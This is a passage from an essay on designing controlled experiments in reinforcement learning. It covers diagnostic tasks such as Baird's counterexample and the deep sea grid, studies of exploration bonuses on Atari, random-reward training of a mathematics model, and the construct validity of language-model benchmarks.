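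Hooker also advised researchers to measure what the theory predicts. Both explanations were about the size of the search, so the right measure was the number of search steps, not the running time. In reinforcement learning, someone who believes a bonus makes an agent visit more states should measure how many states it visits as well as its return.

### From the claim to the experiment

Applied to reinforcement learning, this approach gives a procedure with six steps:

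1. State the claim precisely enough for a result to contradict it. "Method A is better" is too vague, but "method A's bonus helps the agent find rewards that are many steps away" can be tested.
2. Name the property of a task that the claim depends on, which here is the distance to the reward.
3. Find or build a task in which this property decides the outcome, preferably one where it can be varied.
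4. Write down what the claim predicts, and what rival explanations predict, before running anything.
5. Add a task on which the method should make no difference.
6. Run a standard benchmark to see whether the effect survives outside the controlled experiment.

Step 5 guards against crediting the wrong cause. If method A also wins where rewards are close by, it may simply have better settings.

Researchers have already built diagnostic environments for many properties. Baird's counterexample (1995) tests whether an algorithm stays stable when it learns about one policy from another policy's data. The textbook version has seven states, and every reward is 0, so every state's true value is 0. The agent visits all seven states equally often, but the policy it has to evaluate always moves to the seventh. The algorithm uses eight weights to estimate the values, as 2wᵢ + w₈ for each state i from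 1 to 6 and w₇ + 2w₈ for state 7.

Suppose that the first six states all have the estimate U and the seventh has the estimate L. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of α, the average update is

change in U = (α/7) × (−10U + 9.88L)

change in L = (α/7) × (−12U + 11.83L)

These estimates grow without limit from almost any nonzero starting point. With α = 0.01, they eventually double about every 290 updates. The same seven states also provide the comparison for step 5. If the agent follows the policy it is evaluating, it stays in the seventh state and L shrinks towards 0. A method that fixes the instability should stop the growth in the first case and make little difference in the second.

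RiverSwim, which Strehl and Littman described in 2008, tests exploration. The agent swims along a short row of states in a river with a current. Swimming downstream always works and leads to a tiny reward at that end. Swimming upstream often fails, but the reward at that end is much larger, so an agent that settles for the first reward it finds never learns the better policy.

Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) point out in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* that RiverSwim has a fixed size, so it can't show how a method's performance changes as the problem gets harder. Their collection of diagnostic environments varies the difficulty. Each experiment also fixes the number of episodes and the analysis in advance, and should take under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

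One of these experiments tests memory. The agent sees a cue, −1 or +1, only at the first step, and has to choose the matching action at the last. An agent without memory can only guess once the episode has more than one step. Osband and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 100. DQN learned nothing beyond length 1. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did well up to length 30 and was close to guessing beyond that. Its training passed error signals back over only 30 steps, which explains the cut-off. Testing only at length 20 would not have revealed this limit, and testing only at length 40 would have suggested that the agent had no memory.

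### Testing a claim of better exploration

Suppose the claim is that Bootstrapped DQN explores better than DQN. DQN explores with ε-greedy, taking a random action 5% of the time in these experiments. Bootstrapped DQN trains several value estimates and uses the differences between them to decide what to explore. If this works, its advantage over DQN should grow as the path to the reward gets longer.

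The Behaviour Suite's "deep sea" task varies this length. The agent starts in the top-left corner of an N by N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. It gets a reward of 1 only if it goes right at every step. Each move to the right also subtracts 0.01/N from its reward, so an agent that follows its early rewards learns to go left. The action that means "right" is chosen at random for each cell and then stays fixed, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action.

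An agent that acts at random finds the reward with a probability of 1 in 2ᴺ per episode. An agent that always heads for a cell with an untried action needs far fewer episodes. It can reach only N(N + 1)/2 cells, each with two actions, so it explores for at most N(N + 1) episodes.

| Grid size N | Episodes until random play first finds the reward, on average | Most episodes a systematic explorer needs |
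|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 110 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 420 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 930 |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 2,550 |

The measure is how quickly learning time grows with N. Suppose a method takes 1,000 episodes at N = 10 and 4,000 at N = 12. If this growth continues, it will need about a million at N = 20, and it is doing no better than random search. If another method takes 1,000 episodes at N = 10 and 4,000 at N = 20, its learning time grows only with the square of N. Both methods take the same time at N = 10, so a test at that size alone couldn't tell them apart. Better settings might halve a method's learning time at every size without changing how fast that time grows.

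Osband and colleagues ran DQN, Bootstrapped DQN and A2C on grids from N = 10 to N = 50 for 10,000 episodes each. Over that many episodes, random play has a 46% chance of finding the reward at least once at N = 14, and a 1% chance at N = 20. They counted an agent as having learned once its average loss per episode, compared with the best policy, fell below 0.9, which requires collecting the reward in roughly a tenth of its episodes. Only Bootstrapped DQN performed well on large grids.

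Bootstrapped DQN scored about the same as DQN on most other tasks in the suite, and both failed the memory test, as expected of agents without memory. This comparison shows that the advantage was specific to exploration. Osband and colleagues also varied the number of value estimates. Bootstrapped DQN failed on large grids with fewer than 10 estimates but solved them reliably with 10 or 30, which is good evidence that the set of estimates causes the improvement.

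Another check would be to reward every move to the right, so that the agent no longer has to search for a distant reward. If Bootstrapped DQN still learned much faster than DQN, something other than exploration would be helping it.

### Exploration bonuses on Atari

A method can explore better in deep sea without doing better on Atari, because exploration may not be what limits the agent there. For years, researchers judged exploration methods largely by one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Many of these methods add a bonus to the game's reward:

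reward for learning = game reward + β × bonus

The bonus is larger for unfamiliar states, and β sets its weight. Published scores on the game rose quickly, but the papers used different learning algorithms and amounts of training.

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested four of these bonuses in the same Rainbow agent. They trained each version for 200 million frames, with sticky actions and five runs per game, and compared the results with those of a Rainbow agent that used ε-greedy exploration.

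On Montezuma's Revenge, three of the bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. The newest of these was no better than the older ones. On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses gave no visible improvement, and on one of them, Gravitar, ε-greedy did significantly better. Across 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and did about as much harm on others.

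Researchers had chosen the hard games because DQN with ε-greedy exploration did badly on them. On most of them, Rainbow, a stronger agent, did as well with ε-greedy as with the bonuses. The label "hard to explore" therefore partly described DQN's weaknesses. In deep sea, you can calculate the difficulty of random search from N, whichever agent you are testing.

One possible explanation is that researchers had tuned the bonuses for Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested this by retuning two of them on five other games. Scores rose on those five, but the bonuses still helped little on all but a few of the others. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either. The results support the claim that bonuses help on Montezuma's Revenge, but not the broader claim that they improve exploration across Atari.

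### An experiment in four rooms

Jordan and colleagues studied exploration in a gridworld of four connected rooms. One goal is 10 steps from the start and gives a reward of 5, and another is 17 steps away and gives 10. If every move worked, the far goal would be better for any discount factor above about 0.91. But a third of the time, the agent makes a random move other than the one it chose.

They compared two ways of exploring to find out whether exploration improves the policy everywhere, or only in the states that the agent often visits. The first adds a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given state. The second restarts each episode in a state the agent has already visited, favouring those it has visited least.

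A benchmark would report the return from the starting state, which can't answer this. Jordan and colleagues instead measured how far the policy's values were from the best possible ones across all states:

distance = √(sum over all states of (value under the policy − best possible value)²)

Across 100 runs per method, exploration improved the policy over a larger part of the grid, and restarts improved it over the largest part. Restarting in rarely visited states worked about as well as starting each episode in a random state. To the researchers' surprise, none of the methods came close to the best values possible for agents that always take a small share of random actions. They suspect that the algorithm's step size should have shrunk over time, but left this for another experiment.

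In a second experiment, they varied β from 0 to 5. A larger β made the agent's choices more varied, especially early on. If β was too low, the agent got stuck going to the near goal. At β = 5, it practically ignored both goals until the bonus had faded. In a third experiment, agents with restarts spent more time in the far room than agents with only the bonus, for both values of β and every rate of random moves tested.

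A larger bonus for unfamiliar actions will almost always make behaviour more varied, so predicting this was not a demanding test. The finding that β has to suit the size of the rewards is more useful, because other researchers can use it to judge when the method is likely to fail. Restarts also require an environment that can start in any state the agent has visited, which is possible in a simulator but rarely with a real robot.

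### Random rewards and fresh mathematics problems

Controlled experiments can also help explain why random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, think training strengthened habits such as reasoning in code that the model never runs. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, limits changes in a token's probability. GRPO makes the tokens in rewarded answers more likely and those in unrewarded answers less likely, and these changes cancel out on average if rewards are random. But once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, GRPO can only lower it, and after a fall of more than 20%, GRPO can only raise it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be corrected in both directions. For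 a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward correction can apply. As a result, tokens that were already likely tend to become likelier.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested two explanations for Qwen's improvement. If Qwen improves because it is good at mathematics, random rewards should also help on new problems, but if it has memorised MATH-500, they should help only on problems it has seen. To get problems the model can't have seen, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 operations. They trained Qwen on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, all with 5 operations in one experiment and all with 10 in another.

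Only correct rewards steadily improved the model, which ended up beating the best of 16 attempts by its original version. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. The paper also found that using the official chat format made the model's starting score much lower, so the model made much of its apparent gain by getting used to the format.

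The new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways, which weakens the test. They are long calculations with decimal answers, and the model gets partial credit for close answers. According to the paper, random rewards mainly strengthen tokens that are already likely, and on the 10-step problems a typical token had a probability of about 0.5. Random rewards may therefore have failed because the problems were difficult rather than because they were new. A better comparison would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500.

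Later studies suggest that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a model of how random rewards can help even when the test problems haven't leaked. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, although neither version contained a real problem whose answer a model could have memorised. Gupta and Joshi find that the studies at least agree that any reward can look useful if the benchmark is older than the model.

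### Does the score measure the ability?

The generated problems test arithmetic, but people usually want to know about mathematical reasoning in general. Whether performance on arithmetic is good evidence of general mathematical reasoning is a question of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts reviewed papers from six leading conferences and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, its task and metric, and what its developers claimed.

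| Practice | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2 |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4 |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2 |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |

About half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

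The review recommends measuring only the intended ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a strict format, so a model can fail because of the format alone. Developers can test the format separately or allow retries. The test cases also have to be representative. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so high marks on them are weak evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers.

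Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A model has to read the problem, reason about it and do the arithmetic, and a mistake in any of these gives a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues suggest having models answer with a formula for the grader to calculate, so that arithmetic mistakes don't count as poor reasoning. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but think its developers should have explained how it relates to logical reasoning.

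Part of construct validity, similar to step 5 of the procedure, is that scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not with scores on tests of unrelated ones. This is easier to show for a narrow ability, such as remembering one cue for 30 steps, than for a broad one, such as reasoning, because people agree on what a test of the narrow ability has to contain.

### Do results on small tasks carry over to large ones?

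Diagnostic environments are small, and a method that works in a gridworld may fail with a large neural network and images as input. Jordan and colleagues accept that large networks cause problems of their own. For example, a bonus for unfamiliar states can fail because the network can't distinguish them from familiar ones. They recommend testing this separately.

Some controlled experiments are also possible in large environments. Jordan and colleagues suggest saving a partly trained agent, continuing its training briefly with one exploration method, measuring the effect, then returning to the saved copy to try another. This takes much less computation than training every version from the beginning.

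Osband and colleagues compare their suite to the small tests that programmers run on parts of a large program. Suppose a team adds a new exploration method to an expensive agent and the agent's score doesn't change. The method may not explore well, or exploration may not have been the problem. A small test can help distinguish these possibilities. In 2019, running DQN on the entire suite cost less than $6.

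The objection still holds in part. Failure in a small environment is strong evidence against a claim that should hold there, but success doesn't show that the property matters in large environments. The exploration bonuses that failed to help on most Atari games are an example, and they are why the procedure includes a standard benchmark.

### Can researchers build tasks that favour their method?

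Deep sea warrants suspicion because Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy worked on both Bootstrapped DQN and the Behaviour Suite, which includes the task. Bootstrapped DQN's result on deep sea would be poor evidence that it is the best exploration method.

Hooker replies that controlled experiments use atypical problems on purpose, because they aim to isolate an effect, not to pick a winner. The evidence from deep sea is that Bootstrapped DQN's advantage grows with path length and mostly disappears on tasks that don't need exploration. Anyone can also check that random play has a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of success. Hooker adds that standard benchmarks have a similar bias, because problems enter the literature in papers about algorithms that solve them, and new algorithms then have to do well on those problems to get published.

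This answers the objection for claims about why a method works, if the researchers include a comparison where the method should make no difference, tune the older method as well as the new one, and report failures. A fixed suite helps because its users don't choose the tasks or the analysis. The objection still holds for claims about how methods rank, since a task built to show one method's strength can't fairly rank it against others.

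### What if reviewers expect a leaderboard?

In 1995, Hooker asked journals to publish studies of algorithms that fail badly, if readers could learn from the failure. Jordan and colleagues' survey of papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference shows how far reinforcement learning had moved in that direction. About a third of the 144 papers with experiments contained scientific tests, but at most 13 (9%) did so without also comparing methods on a benchmark.

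The survey covers only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers reject work without a benchmark or researchers seldom submit it. It does show that papers with scientific tests can be published. Researchers who need a benchmark table can add a diagnostic experiment with little extra work, and the Behaviour Suite automatically produces a one-page report for a paper's appendix. They can also describe their benchmark results as examples of what may happen, as Jordan and colleagues advise, instead of doing the hundreds of runs that a reliable ranking can require.
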